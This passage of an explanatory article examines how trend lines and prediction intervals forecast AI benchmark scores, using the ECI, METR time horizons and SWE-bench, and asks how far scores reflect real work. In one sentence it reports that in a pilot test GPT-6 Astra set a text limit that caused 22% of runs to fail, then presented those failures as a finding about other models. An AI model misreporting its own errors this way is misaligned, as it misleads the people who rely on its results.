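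The doubling time would change more if the error grew with the length of the task. Suppose METR's four-minute tasks have the right length, but its eight-hour tasks would take a typical expert sixteen hours, because unusually skilled people set the times. Going from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would then take 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9, so a measured doubling time of 131 days should have been about 114 days. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check for such an error.

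## Checking forecasts against later results

A fitted line predicts a single score for any future date, but a new model's score will rarely match it exactly, so a useful forecast includes a range. The range has to cover both the error in the line, which is fitted to a small number of models, and the scatter of new models' scores around the line. It usually leaves out the chance that the trend will change.

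### From a line to a range

The textbook 90% prediction interval for a straight line is

forecast ± c × s × √(1 + h)

Here s is the typical distance of the models from the line, and h comes from the leverage formula with t set to the forecast date. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's scatter around the line, and h accounts for uncertainty about the line. The multiplier c comes from Student's t distribution, which has longer tails than the normal distribution to allow for s being estimated from a few points.

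For the 13 reasoning-model records in the September 2026 ECI table, the residual standard error s is 1.16 points. The multiplier c for a 90% prediction interval is 1.80 (a normal distribution would give 1.64). On 9 November 2026, the fitted line reaches 167.9 and the leverage h is 0.48. The margin is c × s × √(1 + h) = 1.80 × 1.16 × √1.48, or 2.5 points, so the interval runs from 165.4 to 170.4.

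Without the 1 under the root, the range would be 166.4 to 169.3. That narrower band covers only the uncertainty in the line's height, so too many new models would fall outside it. More records would narrow the band but wouldn't reduce the scatter around the line. The band also widens with distance from the data. From June 2027, a year after the latest record, the error in the line becomes larger than the scatter.

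The expanding-window test can check intervals as well as single forecasts. A line fitted to the first five records is used to forecast the sixth, then a line fitted to the first six is used to forecast the seventh, and so on, for eight forecasts in total. Seven of the eight scores fall inside their 90% intervals, and the other, GPT-5.5 Pro's, falls outside by less than a tenth of a point. But this was an easy test, because the forecasts were for only three to nine weeks ahead and all the scores come from one version of the index.

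The formula fails when the trend changes. The five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a forecast of 129.2 for 12 September 2024, with an interval from 125.6 to 132.8. That day, o1-mini came out and scored 136.6. The five earlier scores could not have shown how likely a new type of model was. Forecasters have to estimate that chance from other evidence, such as how often past trends have changed, or publish forecasts from several curves.

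### How Epoch AI made its September 2026 interval

The textbook formula also treats every score as exact. Epoch AI allows for errors in the scores as follows:

1. Re-estimate the whole index 500 times from resampled data.
2. In each version, fit a line to the records and note its intercept a, its slope b and the scatter s around it.
3. For the chosen date, spread possible scores around each of the 500 lines with Student's t distribution.
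4. Average the 500 distributions and take the 5th and 95th percentiles.

In symbols, the chance that the next frontier model scores below x at date t is

F(x | t) = (1/500) × sum over all versions of T((x − a − bt) / s)

where T is the cumulative t distribution. For 9 November, this gives an interval from 164.4 to 173.9, almost twice as wide as the textbook one.

The interval extends 6.0 points above the line but only 3.5 below. One likely reason is that the highest score is biased upward. The record-setting models can differ between versions of the index, so a model that scores high by chance in one version can enter that version's frontier and raise the line.

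The interval is still slightly too narrow even if the trend holds. The 500 versions mainly reflect errors in the scores, and the formula has no term like h for possible error in the fitted line due to the scatter of the 13 models. Adding that term, using the scatter from the main fit, would widen the interval by about 4% and move its upper end to just above 174.

### Claude Fable 5.2

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and it scored 174. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The table compares four forecasts for that date.

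| Forecast | Central value | 90% interval | Result above central value | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seven records, textbook formula | 165.4 | 160.2–170.6 | 8.6 | 78 |
| All 13 records, textbook formula | 167.9 | 165.4–170.4 | 6.1 | 77 |
| Last six records, textbook formula | 170.3 | 167.2–173.4 | 3.7 | 19 |
| All 13 records, Epoch AI's method | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 | 6.1 | 11 |

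The interval score adds the width of the interval to a penalty if the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the result and the nearer end. Epoch AI's interval is 9.5 points wide and has a penalty of almost zero. The textbook interval around the same line is only 5.1 points wide but has a penalty of more than 70.

A published score of 174 could be anything from 173.5 to 174.5 before rounding, so we can't tell whether the model's score fell within Epoch AI's interval. This hardly matters, because 173.8 and 174.0 are both at about the 95th percentile of the forecast, and one would be almost as surprising as the other.

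If we treat both forecasts as bell curves with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which matches the width of Epoch AI's interval, a score of 174 is about four times as likely under the steeper line through the last six records as under the line through all 13. Someone who had thought the two lines equally plausible should then raise their confidence in the steeper one from 50% to 80%. This calculation assumes that the score is comparable with the September data and that nobody picked the model for its high score.

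The second assumption is doubtful. Epoch AI's interval is for the next frontier model, but Claude Fable 5.2 wasn't the next one. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both passed Claude Fable 5 by early September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) published its test results for Astra. By November, a model had to beat 169 to set a record. About half of Epoch AI's forecast distribution for that date lies above 169, so roughly one in ten models good enough to set a record that day would have reached the top of the interval, instead of one in twenty.

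GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test of the forecast, but the result depends on which of its scores we use. For the start of September, the trend line gave 165.3, with an interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Lee first scored Astra at 166, less than a point above the line. By November its score had risen to 169, nearly four points above the line but still inside the interval.

Epoch AI had changed its method in the meantime. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified error ranges and lets models be compared directly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The rest of Astra's rise may be due to new test results.

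The proper check is to look up the 13 records in the November index, refit the line to their new scores and see how far above it 174 lies. If all the scores near the top had risen by three points, as Astra's did, 174 would correspond to about 171 on the September scale, well inside the interval. If only the newest models' scores had risen, 174 would still be surprisingly high.

Scores at the top of the index are also harder to estimate than those in the middle. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the ECI, in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath corresponds to an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% corresponds to 176, give or take 4. The second estimate is less certain because the test is close to saturation at that score. A related problem is that perfect scores must be clipped, or moved slightly below 100%, before the formula can use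 them. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the size of this adjustment affects the index.

Bogaart and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5.2 is "just one data point", but a second soon followed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes these two models as the top two on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra must therefore have scored at least about as high as the older Astra, which scored 169, so it is also above the September line. Luck is a less convincing explanation for two high scores from different developers' models than for one, but these results don't rule out a shift in the scale, which would have raised both.

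The September forecast also covers 1 January 2027, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.4. A new record before then must beat 174, which leaves only the top 2.4 points of that interval. Refitting the line to the current index would give a better forecast of the next record.

### Six routes to a forecast

One outcome isn't enough to judge whether a forecasting method works in general, so Pimpale and colleagues tested theirs on past data before using it. Their expanding-window test on 38 models, published in February 2025, compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Each uses either release date or training compute to predict the score directly, through Elo ratings, or through the first principal component.

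The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The two-step methods let the S-curve use weaker models too, and their first step, predicting capability from release date, is easier to estimate than a direct fit. A direct fit must estimate the position and steepness of an S-curve from the few models that set records on one benchmark. The first step of the two-step methods instead fits a straight line, which accounts for more than 91% of the variation in capability among frontier models. The capability measure combines several benchmarks or many people's votes, so one lucky test result affects it less.

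An extra step doesn't always help, and forecasting from compute through Elo gave the largest error. The compute figures cover only the first stage of training, not the later training on human feedback, which may affect people's votes more than it affects test scores. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date is useful because it reflects better methods as well as growing compute.

The next step was to forecast almost a year ahead, but these errors provide little evidence of how accurate such a forecast would be. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and each included few frontier models.

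### What happened by January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. They made a low forecast for their simple setup and a high forecast that also used the best public results. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) and RE-Bench, where a score of 1 equals a human expert's result.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores reported by the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of those scores from 421 people surveyed around the start of that year.

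| Test | Best score when the survey closed | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Best reported by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best reported scores come from setups that developers had tuned, so they should be compared with the high forecasts. The high forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. These results don't test the low forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, the low forecast of 54% is 27 points below the best reported score of 80.9%, but most of that gap could come from the setup. Testing the low forecasts would require running late-2025 models with the same three tools and the same limits on messages and text.

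The only forecast for RE-Bench is the low one, 0.73, based on runs for which METR had put little effort into the setup. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 1.13 on five of the seven tasks. The forecast was probably too low, but it is unclear by how much.

Comparing each forecast with the assumption that scores will not change shows how much the trend adds. On SWE-bench Verified, repeating the old best score of 71.7% would have given an error of 9 points, not much worse than the trend forecast's 6. On Cybench, it would have given an error of 47 points, compared with 16 for the trend. The trend forecast therefore improved on the no-change assumption far more on Cybench, even though its error there was larger.

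The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because of the assumed ceiling of 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. Multiplying the forecast of 87% by a ceiling of 90% to 95% gives 78% to 83%, a range that includes the outcome. This calculation overstates the correction, because a curve refitted with a lower ceiling would be steeper. Epoch AI also doubts that faulty problems kept scores near 80%, because the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

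The Cybench forecasts, by contrast, were too low. In early 2025, the high and low forecasts were only 11 points apart, which Pimpale and colleagues thought was because few people had yet worked on setups for the test. Later work on setups could therefore raise scores faster than the past trend implied. They had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of their models predated the reasoning era. Many survey respondents underestimated Cybench too. Epoch AI suggests that some of them hadn't extended the trend, but extending it brought the forecast only 4 points closer to the actual score.

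Pimpale and colleagues expected the best setups to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, their central date for models matching the experts was December 2026, with a range from August 2025 to May 2033. If we accept the score on five tasks, Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts in November 2025, about a year before the central date and three months after the start of the range. The forecast range included that date, but a range of almost eight years would have included most plausible outcomes, so we can learn little about the method from this result.

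### A scenario with two trend lines

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

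The scenario's forecast for time horizons shows why forecasters should keep the exact curve they published. AI Futures Project compared METR's results, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, with two curves and reported both comparisons. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical curve from the forecasting model behind the scenario. But the graph published with the scenario in 2025 showed a different curve because of an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that one. The same measurements can therefore put progress on schedule or about a third behind the forecast pace, depending on which curve is used.

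### Writing a forecast that others can check

A forecast is easiest to check if its author settles the following points before the results come in:

1. **The test and its version.** The forecast should also say what happens if the test changes. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on a prediction market, uses the latest official scores at the end of the year if Epoch AI revises the index. It lets the person who settles the question adjust them if their meaning changes. That is a workable rule, but it leaves room for argument. Refitting the same old models to the revised scores leaves less.
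2. **The setup.** "Best reported score with any tools" and "score in this simple setup" are different quantities, as the two SWE-bench Verified forecasts show. For a test with several parts, the forecast should say whether a result on some of them counts.
3. **The date and the model.** AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the survey described above, asked for the best performance on SWE-bench Verified "by December 31st 2025". The wording should also make clear whether a model counts from its release or from the day someone publishes its score. A forecast for "the next record" should apply to the first one that arrives, even if a later one is more striking.
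4. **The range and its probability.** The author should say whether the range covers errors in the scores and whether it allows for a change in the trend.
5. **The data cutoff.** Some people answered the survey before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, and others answered afterwards. Their forecasts started from different facts. A saved copy of the data and the fitted curve lets anyone repeat the calculation later.

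Epoch AI's September forecast has a data cutoff, a date, a range and a probability. It lacks a rule for revisions, which mattered within ten weeks. With such a rule, a forecast for the first record after the cutoff would read: "The first new record after 1 September 2026 will fall inside the 90% interval for its release date, calculated from that day's ECI table. If Epoch AI has revised the index by then, we will refit the line and the interval to the same 13 models' new scores before checking."

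## What a rising score says about future capability

A forecast that the ECI record will reach 180 predicts a score, but people usually want to know what AI will be able to do, such as run a research project or take over part of an office job. Inferring this from the score requires three further assumptions: that the causes of past progress continue, that the benchmarks resemble the work, and that a gain in score corresponds to a known gain in practice. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or 51%.

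### What the release date stands in for

Release date works as a horizontal axis because computing power, data and methods have all grown over time. Mertens and colleagues separated some of these causes in their study of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their formula is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ c + period + developer + residual

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro and c is its training compute. The period term covers methods that spread through the field, and the developer term covers whatever one company consistently does better than others. The residual is the part of an individual model's score that the other terms don't explain.

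Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Over the study period, improvements in shared methods had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, which adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 7.5 = 0.69. The compute behind the top-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold, which adds 2.9, about four times the gain from shared methods. This fits Mertens and colleagues' estimate that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Compute accounted for 77% in the early leader, Llama 2 70B, and 88% in the late one, GPT-4.5.

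The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates growth at the real frontier, because GPT-4 was already available and stronger than Llama 2 70B. Developers with large budgets may also have better data and engineers, and the developer term removes only the constant part of that advantage. Still, the result suggests that the date on a frontier chart is mostly a proxy for spending on compute.

Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. The trend in small models' scores therefore owes much more to better methods than the frontier trend does, and would probably be more likely to continue if computing budgets stopped growing.

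The next table uses the formula to show how a change in spending could affect the top score. The score starts at 50%, and shared methods keep multiplying the effect of compute by 3.5 a year, roughly the rate in the study. The growth rates for compute are invented.

| Growth in training compute | Log-odds gained per year | Score after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1.22 | 92% |
| Threefold a year | 0.81 | 83% |
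| None | 0.43 | 70% |

An analyst who fitted a line to the log-odds during years of tenfold growth would forecast 92% in all three cases, because the dates contain no information about future budgets. Mertens and colleagues warn that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate.

A new method can also make scores rise faster than the trend, as the first reasoning models did. The study provides little evidence about that change because its data end six months after those models appeared, and its compute figures leave out the computing power a model uses to answer each question. An analyst who extends the ECI trend today is therefore also assuming that newer sources of progress, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, will keep raising scores.

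### Whether benchmarks resemble the work

Benchmark makers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can train models on the same kinds of task. Testers also write new tests that current models fail and retire those that models have mastered. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that many benchmarks compare new models with older ones rather than with people.

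Scores from one developer show how much the choice of test matters. The table compares two models on five tests reported in OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath tier 4, version 2 | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacks that use known software flaws) | 78.5 | 100.0 |
| A similar test with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5 | 39.0 |
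| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5 | 40.9 |

GPT-6 Astra is better on every test, but the pace of progress differs between them. In log-odds, which account for the ceiling on scores, the gain was about 2.1 on FrontierMath and 0.5 on the data science tasks. The FrontierMath figure is rough because a score of 97.6% corresponds to one wrong answer in 41.

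OpenAI made the test with recent flaws because models' training data might have included the older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points lower on it than the 100% it got on the older flaws. Some of that drop may be due to harder flaws, but a forecaster who had seen only the 100% score would have badly overestimated what the model could do with new ones.

A broad index reduces the influence of any single test but hides differences between fields. In September, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind GPT-6 Astra on the overall index but three points ahead in software engineering.

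### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure how well AI can do its own employees' work. The tasks fall into five categories and include graphic design and planning research projects. Graders check each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and only a score of 100% means that AI could take over the task. In October 2026, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

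Hong and colleagues explain that a 65% score doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Hong published another round in November, with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the ECI, but they averaged 82% and 65% respectively on Hong's test. The test covers one small organisation, so the 17-point gap may not hold elsewhere. The gap does show that two models with nearly the same index score can perform very differently as employees.

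An average of this kind can rise for a long time before the model passes any task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |

Real errors aren't independent, but the pattern explains why useful automation could arrive suddenly after years of steady gains in the average score. It also means a trend line fitted to average scores is a poor guide to when AI will automate a task.

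Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Removing mastered tasks lowers the average score, so an analyst tracking automation over time should keep them in the data and count how many tasks pass.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update included tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

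Models improved on these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It isn't clear how this rating fits with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Nobody can fit a meaningful slope to two verbal ratings, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. It would help if the same people graded old and new models' work together, without knowing which model produced it.

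A model can be on trend in one kind of work and still make poor decisions in another. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR judged the gain to be roughly on trend. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

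METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially stronger than its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reaches the same conclusion from early results on InnovationEval, a separate Epoch AI test. A forecast based on coding and mathematics scores should therefore include a separate estimate of how much of the target job depends on judgment.

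### Horizons measured inside companies

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, already noted that their relation to real-world impact was unclear.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are far longer than those measured inside AI companies. For the best model on 1 September 2026, a conversion from the ECI gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

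Naam's OpenAI data come from OpenAI's November 2026 post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and the Google data come from the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Reports of OpenAI's results support the direction of the argument. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours.

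That last figure allows a rough check of the 12 minutes. If METR's success curve passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about 2.8 hours, its steepness β is 0.40 and its 50% horizon is about 2.1 hours. If the two figures describe the same agents and tasks, they are therefore compatible only if success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

The gap then depends on the chosen success rate. With a β of 0.7, as in the earlier example of METR's formula, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 105 hours. The two 50% horizons, 105 hours and 2.1 hours, differ by a factor of 50, while the 80% horizons differ by a factor of 133.

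Some of the gap also comes from comparing a company's models with a stronger model. When Naam instead uses the horizon implied by each company's own model, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, well beyond the 16 hours above which METR considers its measurements unreliable, so the argument is stronger against people who extend the trend than against METR's measurements.

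### Are the tasks comparable?

The best reply to Naam is that some tasks inside a company may be impossible, an objection that Naam's article attributes to critics. An employee may ask an agent to fix a bug without giving it access to the right files, or to test an idea that can't work. METR knows that its tasks can be done because people have completed them.

Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If the share is q, a model has to succeed on 0.8 / (1 − q) of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. The table applies this to a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours on possible tasks and a β of 0.7.

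| Share of impossible tasks | Success needed on the others | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 2.5 hours |
| 10% | 89% | 1.3 hours |
| 15% | 94% | 39 minutes |
| 19% | 99% | 8 minutes |
| 20% | 100% | None |

The model's ability is the same in every row, so a ratio of 33 could come partly from the mix of tasks. To show how much, OpenAI would need to measure how often skilled people complete the same tasks. The low internal figures are still relevant, because someone who wants to hand real work to an agent also has to deal with unclear instructions and missing access.

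An agent's success depends on the type of task as well as its length. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. A single horizon would poorly describe the agents' performance on either type of task.

This may also explain why OpenAI's descriptions seem to conflict. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail more than one time in five on much shorter ones.

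Forecasts depend most on whether the gap between benchmark horizons and real-work horizons stays constant. If real-work horizons were always 33 times shorter, they would lag by five doublings, or about 1.8 years at METR's 131-day doubling time. If they double more slowly than benchmark horizons, the lag grows. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period for estimating a slope, especially if employees gave the agents harder work as the models improved.

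Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Public data can't show whether this is true. METR had access to internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

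A more direct approach is to measure how much faster people work with a new model. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adapts a language model to a new task. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it worked about 1.8 times as fast.

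This number has a clear practical meaning, but it comes from one task with an easily measured goal. It also compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps over working without AI. With several such studies on different kinds of work, analysts could check whether a given rise in the ECI reliably corresponds to a given amount of time saved.

### The trend as a baseline

A trend can still be useful despite these problems. The ECI kept rising when developers moved from larger training runs to reasoning models, and so did the other three measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison. A mid-2024 prediction that progress would stop when gains from the old method faded would have been wrong on all four. A broad index can keep rising through a change of method because it measures how well models perform, regardless of how developers achieve the improvement.

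Gains on easily checked tasks also seem to carry over somewhat to other work. Models have become better at designing evaluations, and AI now makes some of Epoch AI's charts. The evidence is consistent with a connection between scores and practical ability, but not with a given rise in score always bringing the same practical gain.

The trend is most useful as a baseline for other forecasts. An analyst can compare their errors with

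skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the trend)

Positive skill means that the forecast did better than the trend. For the end of 2025, the trend forecast for tuned setups missed the best SWE-bench Verified score by 6.1 points, and the median answer in a survey of 421 people missed it by 7.1. On Cybench, the trend missed by 16 points and the survey median by 20. The survey's skill was −0.16 on SWE-bench Verified and −0.25 on Cybench. Two results are too few to conclude that a formula beats human forecasters, but anyone who predicts a sudden stop or leap should explain what they know that the trend leaves out.

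### Claims that a fit can and can't support

The examples below assume a careful fit to the frontier, with the checks from the earlier sections.

| Claim | Does the fit support it? | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The ECI record rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026." | Yes | Nothing, if it names the version of the index |
| "If the pace and the scale don't change, the record will rise by about 14 points in the next year." | Yes | A prediction interval, and reasons to expect that compute and methods will keep improving |
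| "The model with the higher ECI will do our work better." | Weakly | A test of both models on that work |
| "AI meets 65% of our requirements, so it can do 65% of our jobs." | No | The share of whole tasks that meet the standard |
| "The horizon will reach a month in 2028, so AI will then do month-long projects reliably." | No | Success rates on real projects, including those that need judgment |
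| "Scores on this test have levelled off, so AI has stopped improving." | No | Results from harder tests and a check for faulty questions |
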